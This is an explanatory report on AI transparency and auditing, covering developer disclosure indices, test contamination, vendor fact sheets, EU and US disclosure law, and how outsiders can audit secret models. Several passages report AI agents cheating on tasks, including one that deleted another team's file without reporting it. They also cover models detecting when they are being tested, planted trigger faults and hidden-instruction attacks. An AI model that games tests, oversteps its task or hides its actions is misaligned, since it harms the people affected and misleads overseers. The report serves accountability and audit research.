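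The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the 2025 result is not directly comparable because the researchers made the index harder. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were revised, split or merged. For instance, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's abilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49.

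Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and emissions of its 2024 model but not those of its 2025 model. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to compile the information on Anthropic and five other companies themselves. The December 2025 edition is still the latest on that page.

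Wan and colleagues argue that companies could disclose more if they chose to. Copyright lawsuits give every developer a reason to say little about its data, yet IBM earned every point in the data part of the index, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's example may not apply to the largest developers, though, because IBM had less to protect. It said its model cost $10 million in total, a small fraction of what a leading model costs. Wan and colleagues also note that developers are most secretive about the models that probably took the most computing power to train.

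### When a model has already seen the test

Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' abilities. None adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data, which makes the results hard to interpret. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer from memory. Its score then partly measures memorization, which doesn't help the model handle new cases.

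If *c* is the share of test questions that the model has already seen, *m* its accuracy on those, and *t* its accuracy on new ones, the published score is

S = c·m + (1 − c)·t

Suppose model A has seen 20% of the questions and answers all of those correctly, but only 70% of the new ones. Its score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. Model B has seen none of the questions and scores 74%. A buyer who compares the scores will choose A, although B does better on new questions. The buyer could work out A's accuracy on new questions from the share of questions it had seen and its accuracy on those, but developers leave those numbers out.

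A developer can search its training data for test questions, which outsiders usually cannot do, but an exact search misses paraphrases and translations. A secret test avoids the problem of test questions in the training data if its questions have never appeared online, but outsiders then have to trust the developer about what the test contained. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests of ability.

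The same thing can happen with the office's own test. In the earlier example, the system got 940 of 1,000 old applications right. Suppose the office had previously given the software firm 300 of those files for fine-tuning, and the model got all 300 right. It would then have got only 640 of the other 700 right, or about 91%. The effect on a small group can be much larger. The system made 18 errors on 60 applicants with irregular earnings, a rate of 30%. If 20 of those 60 were among the fine-tuning files, all 18 errors would have been among the other 40, and the error rate on new cases would be 45%.

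The office can prevent this by setting aside some test files before it shares any data and never letting the vendor train on them. It should also check whether the contract lets the vendor reuse applications sent through the product, because if it does, test files run through the product could later be used for training.

### What vendors write on fact sheets

The index covers companies that develop models, but the office deals with a software firm that buys access to one. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied what such vendors tell US local governments. The GovAI Coalition, a network of over 600 public bodies, has a standard fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions. The researchers read 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 on several topics.

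Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One wrote that it had collected its dataset "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten vendors got the middle score. One of them, which sold a permit-review tool, said it had used old project files from municipal permit departments but did not name the municipalities, so a city could not judge whether its own permits were similar.

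21 of the 39 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. None got the top score. One of the better answers gave a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, but did not explain how the vendor measured it. Another vendor reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90%. A manager would want to know this, but a product can save a lot of time and still make mistakes. The coalition's own review mostly checks that vendors have completed the form, not that their answers are accurate.

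Vendors gave several reasons for holding back. The coalition publishes many completed sheets in a searchable registry, and vendors expect that anything else they send a government may become public under freedom of information laws. One vendor feared that its answers could go "right into your competitor's hands". Another didn't want to reveal its methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without legal staff were especially cautious.

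Other vendors could not have answered fully. Many build on a model such as GPT-4 through an API and have no access to its pretraining data, licensing deals or internal workings. Some suggested that the form offer standard entries for the most common models. This would save time, but the entries could contain only what the developer discloses. In the 2025 index, OpenAI earned 8% of the points for disclosing how it acquires data and none for disclosing the data's properties. When a city asks about the training data, its vendor may therefore truthfully say it doesn't know, and the city has no contract with the developer, which has that information.

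Buyers do not always press for details either. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that she or her colleagues did not want to "get technical" and cared about whether a product solved the problem. That is a sensible starting point, but a city cannot tell whether a product has solved the problem without evidence of its accuracy.

### Marketing, or the start of a conversation?

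Voluntary disclosure could be read as just marketing, and some vendors came close to saying so. One described the fact sheet as a chance to show what set its product apart from the competition, and another wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Developers in the index show a similar pattern. Twelve of 13 published results on what their models could do, but only four both tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

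Kuehnert and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They advise governments not to base technical assessments on fact sheets, and the coalition not to certify products on fact sheets alone. But they think the documents are useful for starting a conversation. When a vendor writes that its results "totally depend on the use case", a city can describe its own use and ask for results on that. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". The two sides could then work on the product together. The researchers would combine such conversations with independent audits, pilot projects and tests.

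The evidence for this reply is weaker than the evidence for the problem. The researchers scored 39 documents, but their evidence that conversation helps comes from interviews. They did not measure whether cities that asked follow-up questions got better information or bought better products. As they acknowledge, their participants had also chosen to work with a coalition that promotes disclosure, so other vendors and agencies may be less forthcoming. A conversation also requires a buyer who knows what to ask and can reject the product if the answers are bad, and many of the cities described earlier had neither the expertise nor the power to do so.

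Still, not everything that companies publish is "just marketing". Anthropic reported that, in agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and that it handled some conversations about tracking and surveillance worse than Opus 5 did. IBM published what its model cost. The index's three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may demand more information than consumers do. One vendor in the fact-sheet study had found that firms that shared more with state and local governments got better opportunities. Companies have a commercial reason to disclose error rates if customers use them to compare products.

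This incentive probably works better for test results than for training data, because a developer may fear a copyright lawsuit over its data more than losing one city's business. It also doesn't make the answers true, so a buyer would want independent checks. But the office can ask questions that are harder to answer vaguely. A vendor can answer "How accurate is your product?" with "high accuracy", as one in the study did. The office could instead ask how many past applications the firm tested, which city had decided them, how many errors it found among people with irregular earnings, and whether the model had seen any of those applications during training.

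## What must developers disclose by law?

A vendor may be unable or unwilling to answer those questions. The office can look for another product, but if every vendor declines, only a law can make someone answer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to disclose information about them. Most of it goes to regulators or to firms that build on the models, and little reaches a deployer directly.

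### Three documents for three readers

Article 53 of the Act requires developers to prepare technical documentation, which authorities can request, and separate information for downstream providers, such as the software firm that sells the sorting product. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The summary covers the main sources, including the websites that supplied the most scraped text. The Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

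A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, turns the first two duties into a *Model Documentation Form*. Developers that sign the code's transparency chapter promise to document at least everything on the form. This helps them show that they comply with the Act but is not conclusive evidence, according to the code's text in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Each reader gets a different selection of the form's entries.

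| Entry on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the developer and model, release dates, and any models it was built from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main design choices in the model, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
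| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Distribution channels | Yes, with levels of access | Yes, with levels of access | Those open to them |
| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
| Other material on offer, such as training data or code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses, and suitable kinds of system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
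| Instructions for integration, and the hardware and software required | No | No | Yes |
| Stages and methods of training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type of data and broad provenance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
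| Scope of the data, such as subjects, regions and languages | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time and computing power | In detail | Roughly | No |
| Energy used in training, and computing power needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |

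Developers must give downstream providers their entries without waiting for a request. The software firm therefore learns what type of data the model was trained on, roughly where the data came from, and how the developer processed it. The entry on provenance has six boxes with labels such as "web crawling" and "user data", and the developer of a large model could truthfully tick all six.

The entries most relevant to the refused application go only to authorities. The entry on the scope of the data might show that the model was trained mostly on text about one country's benefits, and the entry on bias might show whether anyone had looked for the kind of pattern that hurt this applicant. The form has no entry for test results, so the firm could receive everything on its list and still not know how often the model misreads a payslip.

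Authorities also have to request information from the form. The AI Office must specify which entries it wants, give a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities go through the AI Office, for instance to check a high-risk product that one company built on another's model, and everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. A regulator investigating the benefits product could therefore read about the developer's measures against bias, but the applicant could not get them by this route. The European Commission's own argument for regulation, in *AI Act*, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to assess whether they were treated unfairly. One of its two examples is an application for a public benefit.

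### Further questions, trade secrets and open models

The software firm can ask for more than the form contains. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the rule that a developer that signed the code must supply additional information if a downstream provider needs it to understand the model's abilities and limits, or to comply with the Act. The developer must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The firm might ask how well the model reads scanned documents, or whether the developer knows of any problem the model has with irregular earnings.

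A downstream provider would have a weaker claim to a list of training documents, because the duty to disclose does not override trade secrets or other confidential business information. The chapter has no procedure for settling whether something is a trade secret, so the developer decides first. The Act lets downstream providers complain to the AI Office, but a small firm may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

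Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the first two documents if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still have to publish the summary of training content. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Because of this exemption, a firm that builds on a smaller open model may know less about how the developer cleaned the training data than a customer of a closed model does, since the weights reveal little about that data.

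Signatories must keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release. By the time a tribunal hears an appeal, the vendor may have retired the model, but the AI Office could still request a description of it.

The benefits office has none of these rights as long as it buys a finished product. It can read the public summary and require the software firm, by contract, to pass on whatever the developer's confidentiality terms allow. If the office built its own tool on an API, it would become a downstream provider and could question the developer directly.

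### What waits until 2027 and 2028

Sorting people by eligibility for benefits is a high-risk use under the Act, as are many uses in hiring, credit scoring and policing. For these uses, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the company that makes the system and its suppliers, specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. Technical access could be more useful to the software firm than documents, for example by letting it run its own tests on a fixed version of the model. Trade secrets remain protected. Publishers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a firm that simply downloaded a model would get the developer to sign an agreement.

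The maker must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The benefits office would therefore receive the figures it most needs without negotiating for them.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The current dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

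| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties under Article 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, including fines |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, including Article 25 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

In December 2026, the AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to produce its documentation. The original Act gave developers of models released before August 2025 two more years to comply. The amendment rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, but it delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for most uses and by 12 months for regulated products.

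One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the detailed technical specifications that companies can follow to comply. A system that meets them gets a presumption of conformity, so a regulator who disagrees has to show why. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to the Code of Practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

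In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only bought itself time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also object to the delay, because people will apply for benefits throughout 2027.

### California's public summaries

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to describe their training data online. The description must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering twelve topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the sources or owners of the data, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted works.

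Deployers anywhere can read these summaries. The benefits office might learn from the dates that a model's training data end before the last change in the benefit rules, a good reason to put the new rules in the instructions. It could not learn from the summary whether the data included a particular page.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company relies on the US Constitution's protections for speech, property and due process, as described in IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California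 AI training data law* (2026).

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported in May. California replied that the law covers only commercial speech, because it makes companies give consumers facts that help them choose a product (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). An advocacy group expected the appeals court to give its opinion before the end of 2026, and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply (CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026)).

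The trade-secret argument gets stronger as a law requires more detail. Competitors learn little from a high-level summary, but deployers don't learn much from it either. If California wins because its law requires so little, the ruling may not protect a later law that requires a list of datasets detailed enough to help investigate a refusal.

### What US federal agencies can ask for

US federal agencies can refuse to buy a product whose vendor discloses too little. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-26-04, sets out what agencies must request when they buy a large language model. The minimum is an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs.

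An agency that needs more can ask about standing instructions, filters, training steps that affect factual accuracy, and the methods and results of bias tests. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can also ask what the vendor added, such as instructions, filters or fine-tuning. The answer could help the agency tell whether a fault came from the model or from the product around it.

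The memo's purpose limits these requests. The memo implements an executive order against "woke AI" that requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and any additional questions should concern those two principles. An agency could ask about invented benefit rules as a matter of truthfulness, but a question about errors on irregular earnings would be harder to justify. OMB does allow agencies to use the answers more broadly when they compare offers. It also advises them to avoid demanding weights where possible, and acknowledges that when they buy through a reseller, the information they get depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

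M-26-04 does not bind cities or cover national security systems. It also exempts models under a free open-source licence, though agencies should still examine them before use. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable or, at the latest, before extending them. The minimum documentation it requires also adds little for buyers of leading models, whose developers mostly publish such documents already, but it should help more with smaller vendors.

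### The draft clause on AI contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many federal agencies buy through, proposed more demanding terms in March 2026. The draft would have given agencies a summary of every intermediate step between input and output, the methods for retrieving data, and the rationale for the system's decisions, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). As earlier sections explained, nobody can reliably supply such a rationale for a large language model, but a vendor could have complied by handing over the model's own fluent account.

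GSA published a narrower draft in June. It covers only language models that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses. Contractors would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes. They would still have to summarise intermediate processing, explain how the system retrieves information, and say why it sent a request to one model rather than another.

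The draft's rules on changes may be more useful to a deployer. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe three kinds of notice:

- 30 days before a planned change that matters, such as replacing or materially altering a model;
- seven days after finding that a change has made the model more biased, less safe or less accurate;
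- 30 days before withdrawing a model, with a period in which the agency can test its successor alongside it.

An agency with these terms would know when its old test results no longer applied, without having to detect the change from the outputs. It would still need its own records of individual cases, because the contractor must not log the government's data.

The government could also run its own automated tests without revealing the questions. The industry group BSA objects in its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) that companies cannot build products to meet standards they have not seen. But if vendors know the questions, their models may learn the answers in training. The draft already offers a reasonable compromise by requiring the government to explain its decision before holding a contractor liable for the costs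 of removing a system.

A stronger objection is that the main contractor may be unable to make the model's developer comply. The contractor would have to pass the terms on to the developer or get a signed statement that the developer meets them. BSA argues that contractors usually have no power to impose terms on a developer. CGP (2026), a contractors' coalition, likewise argues that firms which only integrate a model cannot compel the developer to disclose intermediate steps. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and that Nvidia warned it would shut out open models, whose publishers may never handle government data.

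This objection matches what vendors told researchers about the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet, so it is more than a negotiating position. But BSA's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, which develop models themselves, so some of the companies behind the objection could supply the information that the others say they cannot get.

The clause was still a proposal when the comment period closed in August. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) described it as a draft for gathering feedback before any further action.

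### Banks and vendor models

US banks have long used statistical models from outside vendors. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recognises that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but still treats validating the product as an important part of managing risk. Good practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

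The guidance gives banks no right to information from vendors, because it is addressed only to banks. A bank can still tell a vendor that it needs enough evidence to validate the product. This pressure is modest, because OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance is not enforceable and that regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a vendor's conventional credit-scoring formula but not a language model that reads loan applications, although the language model is much harder to check. Banks still have to decide for themselves which controls are suitable for the language model.

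Regulators have begun to fill this gap. The OCC (2026), one of the three agencies that issued the April guidance, has a newer framework for bank examiners that covers what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including its use in credit decisions. The framework has parts on vendor risk, testing and documentation. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions examiners may ask and documents they may request (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to go further than the federal bank regulators did (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

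In *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges* (Manoles, 2026), a marketing manager at Thomson Reuters asks how a bank can validate a model without its training data. The question is fair, although his employer sells risk-management products. A bank can partly validate the model by comparing its predictions with repayments on the loans it makes, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a model wrongly marks down applicants with irregular earnings, most of its mistakes will be among the people refused, for whom the bank has no repayment records to check.

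### Should the law require more?

One argument for more disclosure is that buyers have little bargaining power. A city that buys one product cannot make a leading developer answer its questions, and voluntary disclosure has recently declined. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws can end that control. In the EU, giving downstream providers more information would also take little extra work, because developers that use the form have already written the entries on scope and bias for the authorities.

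The objection to sharing these documents with downstream providers is that developers would lose their secrecy. A regulator is legally bound to keep the document confidential, and only a few of its staff see it. But a popular model may have thousands of downstream providers, and a competitor can become one by building a product on the model. Confidentiality terms would deter some leaks, but a developer would struggle to trace a leak to its source.

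The benefit would also be limited, because the form recommends only about 200 words on measures against bias, which would not show whether the office's applicants get fair results. To judge this, the office needs error rates on similar cases, notice of changes, and a list of known weaknesses. A developer can disclose these without revealing its training data, so the trade-secret objection is much weaker here. Even BSA would accept a duty on contractors to name the language models that a government customer uses directly.

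How burdensome a duty is depends on who bears it. GSA's draft would make a contractor responsible for a developer it may have no influence over, and some contractors might stop offering AI to the government. The EU requires a model's developer, which has the information, to document it, and can fine the developer directly. A similar duty in the US would resolve much of the industry's complaint about "flow ups", although publishers of open models might still withdraw them if the paperwork became heavy.

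Requiring developers to disclose more would not ensure that what they disclose is accurate. The AI Office can fine a developer for misleading it, but the software firm cannot verify the entries it receives, and the benefits office depends on the firm to pass them on accurately.

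## How can outsiders audit a model that its owner keeps secret?

The software firm cannot verify what the developer writes about its model, but an auditor might, if the developer grants it special access. Otherwise, an auditor has only black-box access, like any customer. Casper and colleagues reported that, as of early 2024, the known voluntary audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access. This is enough to find common faults, but it usually misses rare ones.

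### What testing by query can establish

Suppose a fault appears on a share p of inputs, and an auditor runs n independent tests on randomly chosen inputs. The chance that the auditor misses the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the fault affects 1 input in 100,000, an auditor who runs 1,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of finding it, and would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance. If a country used the model to process two million applications a year, the fault would affect about 20 people a year.

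The same formula shows what an auditor can conclude when no test fails. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. In a city with 50,000 applications a year, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 150 wrong results.

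The bound is much looser for small groups. If 60 of the 1,000 test cases involve irregular earnings and the model gets all 60 right, the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate for that group is probably below 5%. The auditor also has to recognise failures, so someone must know the right answer for every test case.

The rule holds only if the auditor draws the tests from the same population as the cases the system will later handle, because p depends on the inputs as well as the model. Tests on last year's applications can't show how the system will treat a new form or a new kind of employment contract. In an extreme case, someone plants a fault that appears only when a letter contains a certain phrase. Among ordinary applications p is zero, so an auditor could run a million tests on them without finding the fault, yet it would affect every letter containing the phrase.

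Standard tests have the same limitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model that gets 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a test set right will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but this prediction doesn't extend to real tasks, which aren't drawn from the set. Even changing the instructions can alter a result. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises and found that they cheated 33.0% of the time under ordinary instructions and 8.5% under the strictest ones, though four models cheated more when told not to. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that models' growing ability to detect tests threatens the evaluations developers use when deciding whether to release a model.

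### What a buyer can learn from outside tests

Outside testing is still useful, particularly for comparing models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 78 models and has results from 17 sets of tests. Because Gray Swan runs its own tests on models from many developers, the results are easier to compare than those in system cards. It also keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

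One set of tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the set has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5, the model in our bill-of-materials example, cheated in 4.1%.

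Differences this large would matter to a buyer choosing a model for an agent that can delete files. But the buyer would need to know the exact model, because results vary widely within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The rule of three could also mislead here, because the buyer would learn less about new situations from five runs of one scenario than from five different scenarios.

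The benefits office has less use for a cheating rate, because its product sorts documents and cannot delete anything. It would learn more from Gray Swan's tests of hidden instructions in documents, since an applicant's letter could contain some. Gray Swan also holds public contests in which people search for successful attacks. In one that ran in November 2026, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant. These figures are more relevant to deliberate abuse than results from a random sample of honest applications would be, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. But Gray Swan tested the models, not the software firm's product, and the firm's instructions and filters could raise or lower these rates.

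### How much should an auditor see?

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to testing software without reading or modifying its source code. Their main concern is rare failures. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, and can make those changes step by step instead of waiting to find a failure by chance. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that the model does not show in ordinary use, and the auditor can test the model without its filters.

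They also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, which includes the training data and the developer's internal test results. With these, an auditor could trace a fault to its source, check whether the model had already seen the test questions, and concentrate on areas the developer neglected. Access to internal information also offers some protection against developers gaming the audit. A developer who knows which inputs an auditor will send can correct the model's answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw.

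*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have, mainly because queries give evidence about the system itself. An auditor who finds few examples of irregular earnings in the training data can suspect that the system makes errors on them, but submitting 200 applications with irregular earnings and getting 40 wrong refusals shows that it does. The same test works on different models and can be repeated after every update. It also costs relatively little, covers hypothetical cases and exposes no code or data. The argument holds only if the queries reach the version in use. Outsiders often have to trust that they do, unless the vendor supplies a signed hardware report or a cryptographic proof.

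Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose a regulator allows an error rate of at most 5% for applicants with irregular earnings, and an auditor submits 200 of their applications.

- **If the regulator presumes that the system complies**, the auditor has to show that it does not. Sixteen or more errors would be enough, because a system with an error rate of exactly 5% makes that many only about 4% of the time. A system with a true rate of 10% would fail this test about 86% of the time.
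- **If the regulator presumes that the system does not comply**, the vendor has to show that it does. It would need four errors or fewer, which a system with a rate of exactly 5% achieves about 3% of the time.

A system that made ten errors would pass under the first presumption and fail under the second. The regulator therefore has to decide who bears the burden of proof before anyone runs the tests, and even full access to the model would not settle that question.

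Both papers hold that the access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to establish. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that someone seeking a legal remedy may need further evidence. Casper and colleagues would keep black-box tests and add to them. The papers differ over how often an auditor needs to look inside the model. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an audit tailored to every system would be hard to repeat at scale.

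Cen and Alur have the better argument on the office's main question, how often the product wrongly sorts people with irregular earnings, because the office needs to count errors and can do so without the weights. Queries are much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden trigger or dangerous ability. Even for those claims, the kind of access matters as much as the amount. In the experiments with hidden objectives and behaviours described earlier, investigators often gained more from free control over the model's input than from reading its activations.

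### Objections to deeper access

Developers' first objection is that auditors would learn their trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reply that companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers. In a merger, for instance, a "clean team" examines both firms' secrets but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could similarly work in a secure room at the developer's offices, under a confidentiality agreement, and face financial or professional penalties for a leak. These safeguards are a good answer to the fear that secrets would be published, but they are less reassuring about competitors, because the few qualified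 auditors may work for several developers. Splitting an audit between teams would limit how much any one person learns.

Stealing the weights could do more damage, since a thief who copies the file has the model. Auditors could be targets too. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. De facto white-box access reduces this danger because the auditor runs analyses through an interface and never holds a copy of the weights. The developer still has to limit what the results contain, or an auditor could extract the weights piece by piece.

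Secure hardware can hide the model's weights from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer, so the developer cannot train the model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Training data and chat records can contain personal information, and the law restricts access to some of them. An auditor can often avoid reading individual records by running a search where the data are stored and taking away only totals. For example, the auditor doesn't need claimants' names to count how many fine-tuning examples involved two jobs. Totals for very small groups could still identify someone, so the auditor may have to withhold those. If an auditor has to read individual files to check whether the caseworkers' decisions were correct,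 a secure room and a duty of confidentiality protect privacy better than sending out copies.

The remaining objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A benefits office could not pay that for one product, but the sum is well under 1% of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model, and thousands of customers could use the results. The shortage of auditors may be harder to overcome than the cost. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) notes that few organisations can assess leading models rigorously and securely, and that assessors work inconsistently because they lack technical standards.

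### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same model can justify very different amounts of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. API access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
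| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. Grey-box access, internal records, some training data and staff interviews | Careless safety work and selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. White-box access to every model, plus training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Tampered monitoring systems and collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
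| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors have to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of its internal tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. Even AAL-1 auditors can do things that ordinary customers cannot, such as switching off the filters and reading the model's written reasoning.

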